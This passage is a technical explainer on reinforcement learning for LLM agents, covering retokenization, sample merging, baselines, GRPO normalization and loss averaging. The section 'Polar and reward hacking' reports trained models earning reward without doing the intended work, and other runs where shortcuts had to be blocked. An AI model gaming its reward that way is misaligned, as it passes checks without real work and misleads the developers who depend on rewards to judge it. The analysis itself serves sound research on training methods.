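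But one token in 25 is about 50 times the highest rate Dong and Qin found in ordinary retokenization. They found no clear loss of accuracy even with a tenth of the tokens split. In 18 pairs of training runs on mathematics problems, the runs with the original tokens finished 1.6 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Retokenization that leaves the text unchanged therefore probably does little harm at normal rates. Deleted reasoning and repaired tool calls could do more harm, but the experiment did not test them.

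### One sample per call, and what it costs

The safest method is to make each call its own training sample, with the prompt exactly as the model received it. This works whether or not each prompt extends the previous one, but the trainer processes the same history repeatedly.

Take an episode of 50 calls whose prompt grows by 1,000 tokens a call, from 1,000 tokens in the first call to 50,000 in the last. Each response has 200 tokens, which form part of the next 1,000. With one sample per call, the trainer processes

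$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) + 50 \times 200 = 1{,}285{,}000$$

tokens. Only 10,000 of them belong to the responses that it trains on. One sample for the whole episode would need just the last prompt and the last response, or 50,200 tokens, which is about 26 times fewer. The saving is about 17-fold for attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to all earlier ones, because its cost grows with the square of a sample's length.

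In this example, 96% of the tokens are repeats, and real workloads are similar. *psRL* (2026) measured the share of prefix tokens that also appear in other samples of the same batch when each step is its own sample. The share was 94.5% for the household tasks of ALFWorld, 90.2% for WebShop and 88.9% for an industrial agent.

The other methods are meant to avoid this repetition. The table shows how much computation each one needs for the same episode, with and without a retokenization mismatch in the 25th response.

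| Method | Tokens with no mismatch | Tokens with one mismatch | Prompt used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per call | 1,285,000 | 1,285,000 | As the model received it |
| Merging on an exact token match | 50,200 | 75,400 | As the model received it |
| Putting back the original tokens | 50,200 | 50,200 | Altered from call 26 onwards, if the replacement comes after generation |
| Tree of shared prefixes | 50,200 | At most 50,400 | As the model received it |

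### Merging on an exact match

The trainer can join two calls into one sample if the later prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the earlier prompt and response. Otherwise, it closes the current sample and starts another. In an example from the documentation of the AI company Prime Intellect, the prompt at step 4 of a five-step episode omits some of the earlier reasoning, so steps 1 to 3 become one sample and steps 4 and 5 become another.

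Each response token gets the same probability in the merged sample as it would if the response had its own sample, because a language model's attention covers only earlier tokens. Merging in this way therefore doesn't change what the model learns from a response. It does reduce the number of samples, which can change how much weight the episode gets, depending on how the trainer averages over them.

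A mismatch adds some computation. In the 50-call episode, the first sample ends after call 25 and has 25,200 tokens. The second has 50,200 because it has to start with the complete prompt of call 26. Together they have about 1.5 times as many tokens as a single sample would, but still far fewer than 50 separate samples.

Agent Lightning originally made every call a separate sample. In December 2025, it added the option of turning a whole episode into one sample. The software joined the logged calls into one conversation, located each response by matching its tokens, and masked everything else. Users had to set separate length limits for the combined sample.

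Matching often failed for the reasons above, so the software reported the share of episodes it could not merge. A debugging mode sorted the failures by cause. The developers advised users to keep the history as a list of messages. An agent that pastes responses into one long string can lose the template's markers between turns, and one that trims its responses before reusing them changes the text. In v1.0, He and colleagues merge the stretches of an episode that match exactly and leave the rest separate.

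### Putting the original tokens back

A framework can also keep the tokens the model sampled and use them instead of the retokenized copy. Whether this causes an error depends on when the framework replaces the copy.

Miles replaces them before generation. It keeps a growing buffer of tokens for each episode, tokenizes only the new messages, and sends the whole buffer to the model, so the model receives the same tokens the trainer later uses. *ProRL Agent* (2026), which describes Polar's predecessor, uses the same approach.

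Miles needs some adjustments for each model. For example, it switches off the template rule that deletes earlier reasoning. For Qwen3, it also adds a line break that the template places after each response but the model does not generate. After each episode, Miles compares the buffer with a fresh rendering of all the messages. It logs differences in the model's own text, which LMSYS considers unavoidable, and treats any other difference as a bug.

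He and colleagues object to replacement because it can create the stitched prompt $\tilde{p}_2$. They raise this objection against the frameworks AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, whose proxies replace the tokens when a new request arrives. The objection does not hold if the model then generates from the altered prompt, because training and generation agree. He and colleagues also leave out the buffer to keep training close to deployment. An ordinary model server has no such buffer, so a deployed agent would go back to retokenized prompts.

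Replacing the tokens after generation does cause the error. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on terminal tasks that could take more than 300 turns. Its software first looks for an exact match between calls, then allows small differences at the boundary. If only the text matches, it puts the originally sampled tokens into the training sample, so the next response follows tokens that differ from those in its actual prompt.

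An audit of 1,402 samples found no retokenized tokens among those the model trained on. This confirms that the model had sampled all of those tokens, but not that each followed the right prompt. The average gap between log-probabilities in generation and training fell from 0.021 to 0.013, but Yang, Shi and colleagues introduced a second fix at the same time, which makes the trainer use the same parts of the network that were active during generation. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two fixes.

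### Trees of shared prefixes

Storing the calls as a tree can keep every prompt exact while avoiding most of the repetition. The trainer stores each shared beginning once and starts a branch wherever two calls differ. An attention mask lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in the same call, so every response gets the same probabilities as it would in a separate sample.

Suppose retokenizing the 25th response in the example changes the tokens for "having". One branch contains the rest of that response as the model sampled it. The other contains the retokenized copy, followed by the tool result and calls 26 to 50. They share the first 25,000 tokens, so the mismatch adds at most 200 tokens. Merging on an exact match would have processed those 25,000 tokens twice.

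Model servers reuse shared prefixes when they generate text. Reusing them in training is harder because the loss on a later response also sends gradients back through the tokens before it, so the trainer has to add up the gradients from all branches. Many of those earlier tokens belong to responses that the model is also learning from. *Tree Training* (2025) presents a method that handles prefixes containing such responses as well as fixed prompts.

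MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) reports that merging samples into trees made training 40 times faster without affecting the loss. A speedup that large is plausible for long episodes. In a single episode whose history only grows, merging reduces the number of tokens by a factor of about half the number of calls, so 80 calls would give a 40-fold reduction. Agent Lightning v1.0, by He and colleagues, nevertheless merges samples on an exact match, because trees need special attention code and make it harder to divide the work between processors.

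### What Polar's merging does

Xu and colleagues compared building one training sample per call with Polar's own merging method on the same model and hardware. Over three training steps, merging cut the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. Both fell by a factor of about 5.4, so the time per update stayed at roughly ten seconds. The processors that generated episodes were busy 87.7% of the time, up from 20.4%. The comparison did not measure the quality of the trained models.

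Accounts of how this merging works differ. He and colleagues write that Polar does not replace retokenized text with the original tokens. But Xu and colleagues' own formula does exactly that. For two calls in a row, Polar requires

$$p_{m+1}[1:|p_m|] = p_m$$

which means that the later prompt must start with the tokens of the earlier prompt. The test does not cover the response that comes next. Polar finds the end of that response in the later prompt, discards the retokenized copy and keeps only what follows it, $u_m$. The merged sample is

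$$p_1 \,\|\, a_1 \,\|\, u_1 \,\|\, a_2 \,\|\, u_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, a_K$$

The trainer thus scores $a_2$ after the originally sampled $a_1$, even if the model received a different version of it in $p_2$.

He and colleagues are right about generation, since Polar's proxy records the prompt's tokens without putting earlier ones back into it. Polar does the replacement later, when it builds its samples, and their objection applies there. Xu and colleagues guarantee that every token Polar trains on matches the policy that ran the episode. The formula ensures that the model sampled those tokens, but not that it sampled them after the same context. If a template had deleted the reasoning from $a_1$, the token test would still pass. Unless Polar's separate comparison of the messages caught the difference, the trainer would score $a_2$ with that reasoning in the context, even though the model sampled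 $a_2$ without it.

Later code from NVIDIA, where Xu and colleagues developed Polar, uses the stricter rule. NeMo Gym, the company's library of training environments, has two methods with the same names as Polar's, `per_request` and `prefix_merging`. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.token_id_capture.builder*, `prefix_merging` looks for an earlier call whose prompt and response together match the start of the new prompt. A newer version records which call each request continues and checks that link against the prompt's tokens before joining the two calls. If the link is unclear, the call starts a new sample.

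NeMo Gym's code is a separate implementation, so it does not show how Polar built the samples in the May 2026 experiment. According to the published formula, Polar replaces tokens after generation. Its 5.4-fold speed-up may therefore come partly from joins that an exact match would have rejected.

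## Giving every call the episode's advantage

Once the samples are built, the trainer needs a number to multiply each response's gradient by. The usual approach is to give every call the return of its episode, then apply an ordinary algorithm for single responses. Luo and colleagues allow for a module to divide the return among the calls, but their implementation copies the final return to each one. With GRPO, every token the model writes during an episode then gets the same multiplier.

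Some systems copy the advantage instead of the return. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents*, part of the documentation for another training framework, describes computing one advantage from the episode's final reward and assigning it to every step. It recommends this for tasks where earlier actions affect the outcome but have no detailed rewards of their own. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a model for business agents that use tools, likewise assigns the same advantage to every token the model generated in an episode.

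Giving every call the episode's advantage credits a pointless command as much as a good one in the same episode. The rule can still work because these errors cancel over many episodes. Suppose at some prompt the model opens an irrelevant document half the time, and half of its episodes succeed whether it does or not. With a baseline of 0.5, opening the document has an advantage of +0.5 as often as −0.5, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. Suppose instead that running a certain test raises the success rate from 30% to 70%, and the model runs it half the time. The average advantage is then +0.2 for running the test and −0.2 for skipping it. Training therefore encourages the test without needing labels for which calls mattered, although on long tasks this may take a great many episodes.

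### Baselines that leave the average update unchanged

The cancellation depends on the baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action. For a call with response $a$, the baseline may depend on the task, the prompt and earlier calls, but not on $a$ or anything that follows from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this token by token in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

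The episode's own reward follows from $a$, so the plain group average breaks this condition. A leave-one-out baseline satisfies it by averaging only the other episodes in the group:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) attributes the result to the independence of the samples. For agents, independence requires that nothing the model does in one episode affects another episode in the group. Episodes that write to a shared memory while they run could violate this.

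In the median task, the rewards of episodes A to D are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The leave-one-out baseline for A is the average of 0, 0 and 1, so its advantage is 2/3. With the ordinary group average of 1/2, its advantage is 1/2, before any division by the standard deviation. The second number is three quarters of the first, and the same holds for the other three episodes. In general, the group's rewards add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, and it follows that

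$$R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Including an episode in its own average shrinks every advantage by the same factor. Liu and colleagues point out that a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the same relation for complete agent episodes.

The factor is harmless only if it is the same everywhere. Yu and colleagues discard episodes that end in a timeout or a harness crash, so a group of eight could be reduced to two, and the factor would fall from 7/8 to 1/2. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), on training models to write code for graphics processors, finds a shrinkage of $1 - 1/N$ when a trainer compares $N$ episodes turn by turn. If eight episodes reach turn 2 but only two reach turn 10, the later turn gets a smaller update only because fewer episodes reached it. Leave-one-out baselines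 avoid the problem.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

As mentioned earlier, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $k$ of the $G$ episodes succeed, and let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the successful and failed episodes. The group's update is then

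$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Without the division, $\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma$. The update has the same direction either way, away from the failures and towards the successes.

For a group of eight with four successes, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. With one success, $\sigma$ is about 0.33 and $\sigma^2$ about 0.11. Setting aside differences in the bracketed term, the group with one success therefore produces an update 66% as large as the evenly split group's with the division by $\sigma$, and 44% as large without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, overstates the effect when it says the division makes training focus most on prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, and hardly at all on prompts with a more even split. A lone success gets a very large advantage, but its group has only one,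 and an even split still produces the largest update.

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards weights each small gain in a task's success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a task the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. The trainer therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over tasks instead of the average success rate.

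Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift using 215,608 mathematics problems and the rates at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves them. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because such problems often produce groups with identical rewards, which contribute nothing to the update.

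After 150 steps of the simulation, the problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. This is some support for keeping the division, but each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning one problem could not help or harm performance on another. The standard deviation of 0–1 rewards is never above 0.5, so the division also at least doubles every advantage. Unless the learning rates were adjusted for this, part of the improvement came from larger updates.

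Choosing whether to divide by the standard deviation is therefore largely choosing which tasks to emphasize. *Salesforce Koa* leaves an episode's own reward out of both the mean and the standard deviation. The divisor then does not depend on the episode's own responses, so apart from a cap on extreme advantages, it only changes the task's weight.

### Averaging over episodes or over samples

When a model answers a question in one response, each attempt is one training sample, so averaging rewards over attempts or over samples gives the same baseline. An agent's episode can become several samples, each with a copy of the episode's reward, so the two averages can differ. He et al. give an example of a group of two episodes. One has a reward of 1 and becomes three samples, while the other has a reward of 0 and remains one sample. Averaging over episodes gives a baseline of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, while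 averaging over samples gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4.

To see how this affects a token, suppose the model wrote 300 tokens in each of two episodes, and retokenization split the successful episode into three samples of 100 tokens. Suppose also that the trainer averages over all 600 tokens and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Baseline | Weight of a token in the success | Weight of a token in the failure | Total for the success | Total for the failure |
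|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, over episodes | +1/1,200 | −1/1,200 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 3/4, over samples | +1/2,400 | −1/800 | +1/8 | −3/8 |

With the sample average as the baseline, a token in the failed episode counts three times as much as one in the successful episode. If the failed episode had split instead, the baseline would have been 1/4, and a token in the successful episode would have counted three times as much as one in the failed episode. The model's behaviour and the rewards are the same in both cases.

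The same algebra as before shows what has gone wrong. If episode $i$ becomes $N_i$ of the group's $N$ samples, and $b_{-i}$ is the average over the samples of all the other episodes, then

$$R_i - b = \left(1 - \frac{N_i}{N}\right)(R_i - b_{-i})$$

When all episodes have the same number of samples, the factor in front is $(G-1)/G$, which is harmless. Otherwise the factor differs between episodes, and the model can influence it, for example by starting a subagent or filling its context window sooner. The average update may then not follow the policy gradient. To fix this, the trainer has to leave the sample's whole episode out of the average. If it leaves out only the sample itself, then for any sample from the successful episode above, the remaining rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3 even though the only other episode failed.

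He and colleagues prefer episode averages because they regard retokenization as an accident, and subagents and summaries as internal operations of the harness that should not change the baseline for the whole group. They report that verl Uni-Agent and Polar average over episodes, while slime and AReaL average over samples. Polar's experiments used slime as the trainer, but Xu and colleagues mention an additional step that takes episodes into account when processing rewards. Yu and colleagues compare average rewards between different episodes in OpenForgeRL, which amounts to an episode average because all the samples from one episode have the same reward. A related question, discussed later, is whether one average should cover episodes from different harnesses.

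The 2025 version of Agent Lightning grouped individual calls by task, so each episode counted once for every call it contained. In the median task, the successful episodes have 4 and 6 calls and the failed ones have 3 and 4, so the mean reward over calls is 10/17, or about 0.59. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.84 and −1.20, whereas they would be +1 and −1 if each episode counted once. The distortion is modest here, but it would be much larger in a group where one episode took 20 calls and another took 200.

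### How much one token counts

Even with the right advantages, the trainer has to combine the terms for thousands of tokens into one loss, the quantity it minimizes. Trainers use three kinds of averaging. A token-mean loss averages over all response tokens in the batch. A sample-mean loss averages within each sample, then across samples. An episode-mean loss averages over all the tokens in each episode, then across episodes. He and colleagues attribute the token-mean loss to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the sample-mean loss to the original GRPO, and the episode-mean loss to slime.

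They give an example with three episodes, here called X, Y and Z. X has two samples with 50 and 100 response tokens, Y has three with 30 each, and Z has one with 40. The six samples have 280 response tokens in total. The table shows the weight each method gives to one token, before multiplication by the advantage.

| Episode | Sample lengths | Token-mean | Sample-mean | Episode-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
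| X | 50 and 100 | 1/280 | 1/300 and 1/600 | 1/450 |
| Y | 30, 30 and 30 | 1/280 | 1/180 | 1/270 |
| Z | 40 | 1/280 | 1/240 | 1/120 |

The token-mean loss gives X 54% of the weight because it is the longest episode. The sample-mean loss gives Y 50% because it has the most samples. The episode-mean loss gives each episode a third.

The sample-mean loss is the hardest to defend because it depends on the number of samples. If X had been a single sample of 150 tokens, its share would have dropped from a third to a fifth, and Y's would have risen from a half to three fifths. He and colleagues consider the other two losses sound in theory because neither has this dependence, but they found that the token-mean loss could make training unstable in its later stages when a batch contained many long failures. They therefore chose the episode-mean loss for Agent Lightning v1.0.

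### The bias towards long failures

Liu and colleagues raised a well-known objection to GRPO's loss for single responses that also applies to the episode-mean loss. GRPO's loss divides the sum over a response's tokens by the response's own length. Among correct responses, tokens in short ones then get larger positive weights, so the model learns to favor short correct responses. Among incorrect responses, tokens in long ones get smaller penalties, so the model learns to write longer responses when it is wrong. The episode-mean loss creates the same biases at the level of episodes because it divides by the length of the whole episode.

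Suppose two episodes begin with the same prompt and both fail with an advantage of −0.5, but the model writes 1,000 tokens in one and 4,000 in the other. Their rewards are equal, so the policy gradient gives no basis for preferring either. Dividing by length, however, gives each token a penalty of 0.0005 in the short episode and 0.000125 in the long one. Training then discourages the first actions of the short episode four times as strongly as those of the long one. A coding agent that cannot solve a task could therefore learn to keep trying commands instead of stopping.

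Successful episodes have the opposite bias. In the median task, the tokens in A would probably get more credit than those in D, which includes two pointless lookups. Many developers would welcome that because long episodes cost more, but this preference for shorter episodes would come from the averaging method rather than the reward.

The policy gradient sums the terms for all the tokens in an episode without dividing by the episode's length. The token-mean loss is closer to this because it divides every token's term in a batch by the same number. Liu and colleagues go further and divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. They also drop the division by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

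Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. With Dr. GRPO, they did not, and incorrect responses were much shorter. The experiment changed both divisions at once, but the division by length is more likely to have caused the difference in length. Liu and colleagues also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by response length, although PPO's published objective does not.

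*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the argument but expects little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance in each step. It finds the problem more serious in GSPO, a variant that limits updates per response instead of per token. Because of the balance in GRPO, average length should change little, but failures could still become longer while successes become shorter, which is the pattern to worry about in an agent.

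He and colleagues do not discuss this objection. One compromise would be to sum over all the tokens of an episode, across all its samples, and divide by a constant. Neither the number of samples nor the length of the episode would then affect the weight of a token. But a long failure would again have a large total weight, and He and colleagues blame the instability on batches with many long failures. The episode-mean loss introduces some bias but makes training steadier. That may be a good tradeoff, but plotting the lengths of failed and successful episodes separately during training would be wise, since an average over both could hide the effect.

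### The Agent Lightning v1.0 comparison

He and colleagues compared three settings in their coding runs, using 400 test tasks.

| Advantage | Loss | Reward on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Over samples | Token-mean | 35.0% |
| Over episodes | Token-mean | 33.1% |
| Over episodes | Episode-mean | 38.2% |

Changing only the advantage made the result slightly worse than the baseline, and changing the loss as well made it better. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over different tokens, also rose more slowly with both changes than with the new advantage alone. He and colleagues conclude that the corrected advantages cause entropy to rise and that the new loss controls this rise.

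A possible reason is that the sample average partly compensates for a weakness of the token-mean loss. Suppose a success has one sample of 100 tokens and a failure has three samples of 100 tokens each. With the sample average, the baseline is 1/4, and the total weights are 100 × 0.75/400 for the success and −300 × 0.25/400 for the failure, or +0.19 and −0.19. With the episode average, the baseline is 1/2 and the totals become +0.125 and −0.375. Most of the update then lowers the probability of the model's own responses, which tends to shift probability towards responses it did not try and so raises entropy. The episode-mean loss restores the balance, with totals of +0.25 and −0.25. This explanation requires failed episodes to be longer and to produce more samples than successful ones. That is common for agents that run until they hit a limit, but He and colleagues do not report lengths by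 outcome.

The differences may also be mostly chance. On 400 tasks, the difference between two success rates near 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, or somewhat less when both come from the same tasks. The gap between 35.0% and 38.2% is 3.2 points, or about 13 tasks, and the gap between 35.0% and 33.1% is 1.9 points, or about 8 tasks. The standard error accounts only for the choice of test tasks. Two training runs with identical settings can also reach different success rates, and He and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. The 38.2% is also the highest value observed, at step 128, and picking the highest point on a noisy curve tends to overstate performance.

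The comparison lacks a fourth setting, with sample averages and the episode-mean loss, which would show whether the loss alone accounts for the gain. The samples may also have differed between settings, because He and colleagues mention merging calls only for the two with episode averages. They report the improvement on SWE-bench Verified only for the setting with both changes, so that result doesn't show which change caused it. The main argument for episode averages is that accidental differences in tokenization should not affect the baseline, and this argument is strong enough without the experiment.

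### Polar and reward hacking

Xu and colleagues got worse results with identical credit. Their main runs used merged samples, but they also tried making every call a separate sample with the episode's reward. They report "significant reward hacking", meaning the model earned reward without doing the intended work. They blame noisy credit assignment, because each call received credit for the whole episode without proper normalization by episode or a model that scores individual steps.

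They give no measurements to support this, and they do not say how often the hacking occurred, what form it took, or whether normalization would have stopped it. The explanation is partly plausible. Xu and colleagues note that one coding problem can produce hundreds of single-call samples. If all samples have equal weight, an episode with 200 calls counts ten times as much as one with 20, so a shortcut that happens to occur in long episodes would get a large boost.

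Noise alone is a weaker explanation. Any outcome-based method will reinforce a shortcut that earns the full reward, however carefully the method divides the credit. He et al. also found reward hacking in their coding runs and responded by blocking the shortcuts. Using single calls as samples does not always cause it either. Luo et al. did this on their three smaller tasks and did not report any hacking.

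The number of updates may also have contributed. In Polar's speed comparison, training on single-call samples took over five times as many updates as training on merged ones. If the learning rate was the same, the extra updates could have moved the model much further on the same amount of experience, giving it more opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward. An experiment could separate these explanations by training on single-call samples with and without equal weight for each episode, keeping the number of updates fixed, and counting the shortcuts.

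## Why the signal weakens as tasks get longer

Giving every call the episode's advantage can produce the right update on average, but the model may still learn very little from the number of episodes a developer can run. In any one batch, calls that made no difference to the outcome add noise to the update, and longer episodes usually contain more of these calls.

### Noise from calls that do not affect the outcome

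Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_t)$, so that one episode contributes $A\sum_t u_t$ to the update. Suppose half of all episodes succeed and the baseline is 0.5. The advantage is then +0.5 or −0.5, and $A^2$ is always 0.25. For any one of the model's weights,

$$\text{Var}\left(A\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right) = 0.25\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[u_t^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[A\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right]\right)^2$$

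Terms from different calls are uncorrelated because $u_t$ averages zero whatever happened before call $t$, so the sum contains no products of them. If each response contributes about equally, the sum grows in proportion to the number of calls. The subtracted part is the square of the signal, which is the average update, and is usually small for a single episode.

If a task has ten calls that matter, adding 90 that don't leaves the signal unchanged but increases the variance about tenfold. The trainer then needs about ten times as many episodes for an equally reliable update, and each episode takes more compute.

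Zhang warns against treating this as a universal rule. The variance also depends on the baseline, on which episodes the policy produces, and on how the terms for different calls vary together. Away from a 50% success rate, $A^2$ is no longer constant, and the products can again contribute to the variance.

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) argue that the important quantity is the share of model calls that affect the reward, not the length of the task. They call a situation routine if the final reward has the same distribution whichever response the policy gives, and critical otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is usually critical, while running the whole test suite instead of one failing test is usually routine. The share of critical calls is the decision density, $\rho$. Pernot and Retault compare the episode-level advantage with an ideal step-level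 advantage, which is exactly zero for routine calls. As routine calls are added and the critical ones stay fixed, the ideal step-level advantage's lead in signal-to-noise ratio grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. If the outcome depended on those two alone, $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ would be 7 and, ignoring constants, episode-level credit would need 49 times as many episodes as the ideal method.

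Real step-level estimates would gain less, because they contain errors too. Routine responses also add little noise once the model is nearly certain of them. Pernot and Retault's formula explained 99.9% of the variation in a test environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, but they built that environment to fit the theory, and calls in real tasks do not divide so cleanly into those that matter and those that don't. The theory also implies that when most calls matter, episode-level credit loses little, however long the episode is.

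A fixed baseline adds to the problem. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that GRPO estimates the chance of success at the start of the task and uses that estimate as the baseline for every later call. If an agent deletes a file it needs at call 20, its chance of success may fall to almost zero, but the next 80 calls still get an advantage of −0.5 because the baseline has not changed. A single reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the paper's further argument that the variance of the return can grow exponentially with task length does not apply to such rewards.

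### How many episodes a small effect takes

Suppose that in every episode the model either reproduces the bug before editing the code or does not, and that it does each half the time. Success is near 50%, and reproducing the bug raises it by $d$. After $N$ episodes, each option has $N/2$ results, and the difference between their success rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N/2} + \frac{0.25}{N/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

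An effect of size $d$ equals two standard errors when the number of episodes $N$ is $4/d^2$. That is 100 episodes for an effect of 20 percentage points, and 1,600 episodes, or 200 groups of eight, for an effect of 5 points.

This calculation assumes independent episodes, a fixed policy, an even split between the options, and no link between this choice and others that affect success. If the model reproduced the bug in only a tenth of episodes, detecting the 5-point effect would take about 4,400 episodes. Even with the calculated number of episodes, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

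Longer tasks make detection harder in two ways, even though the number of calls does not appear in the formula. If success depends on many decisions, each one may change the chance of success only slightly, and halving $d$ quadruples the number of episodes needed. Longer tasks also contain more irrelevant choices, and about five in every 100 of these would pass the two-standard-error test by chance.

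Training updates the model after every batch, whether or not the results are statistically significant, so useful changes build up gradually amid random ones. It can also pool experience across tasks if the same habit helps in all of them. The calculation is therefore a rough guide to when the useful changes begin to stand out, and the model can improve before then.

### Good calls in failed episodes, bad calls in successful ones

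In the median task, the trainer penalizes printing `stats.py` in episode C and rewards the two pointless document lookups in D. But all four episodes printed the file, with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the effects on printing it cancel out if each response counts equally. The lookups occurred only in D, so no other episode offsets their +1. The errors are therefore worst for calls that appear in only a few episodes.

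Harmful calls can also receive credit when the agent usually recovers from them. Suppose a careless edit lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, and the model makes this edit in half of its episodes. With a baseline of 0.7, the edit's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, so updates discourage it on average. But 60% of the episodes containing the edit still succeed, and each of those makes the edit more likely.

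To find good calls in failed episodes, *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) manually compared 100 failures on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, with successful episodes. It found that 78 of the failures contained sequences of steps identical to ones in successes, and it counted 38.56% of the individual steps as valid. A step that appears in a success did not necessarily help, since successes contain wasted steps too. In search agents, for example, a successful run can include redundant searches that contributed nothing to the answer (*TRACE*; Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

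A single call can also be partly right. In an example from *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It makes progress by deleting the song from one playlist, but mistakenly loses track of a second playlist that it has already seen.

### Groups in which every episode has the same outcome

In long tasks, it can be much more common for every episode in a group to have the same outcome, which provides no learning signal. Suppose a task has 100 necessary steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and it cannot repair a mistake. Only about 5% of episodes then succeed, so in about two-thirds of groups of eight episodes, all eight fail and the group provides no signal.

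| Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal | Average episodes per group with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 20% | 17% | 10 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |

Larger groups help, but each additional attempt may take hundreds of calls. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 attempts at a problem with a 50% success rate, or 69 at one with a 5% success rate, for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have in a very large group. With eight attempts at the 5% problem, the average update reaches only 54% of the large-group size.

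A model can have an average success rate of 50% and still learn nothing, if it always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would have equal outcomes on their large collection of mathematics problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) measured a share of 58.77% over a complete training run on mathematics, rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. In a 200-step run in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), the share was 69.25%, with every attempt failing in 54.75% of groups and every attempt succeeding in 14.5%.

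The share of groups in which every attempt fails can also fall during training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), it started at about 90% and fell as the policy improved. The early successes were enough to get learning started.

### What outcome credit has achieved

Despite these problems, outcome rewards have produced large gains on tasks with many calls. For example, the coding agent in Agent Lightning v1.0 rose from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. He and colleagues trained it for 208 steps by reinforcement learning alone, with one advantage per episode, using a small open-source harness called mini-SWE-agent. The tasks came from SWE-smith, a collection of 59,136 bugs introduced into 128 real Python repositories. They removed tasks with no problem statement, a missing code branch or more than 200 tests, then selected from the rest by difficulty.

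SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 3 points. A gain of 14.6 points is too large to come from luck in the choice of test tasks. He and colleagues did not train a version with step-level credit, so their result doesn't show whether finer credit would have done better.

Other papers report similar or larger gains. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in five kinds of environment without first showing them example solutions. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents control through code. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected earlier results for several algorithms on ALFWorld and WebShop.

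| Source | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Questions answered by searching | 25.1% | 41.7% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | General tasks in a computer sandbox | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | TextCraft, a crafting game in text | 42% | 89% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | AppWorld, up to 50 turns | 18.0% | 65.8% |
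| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld, with GRPO | 14.8% | 77.6% |

Part of such a gain can come from learning the format of a task. On ALFWorld, a prompt to alternate reasoning and actions raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from 14.8% to 31.2%. Prompting alone did not account for the remaining gain of more than 46 points.

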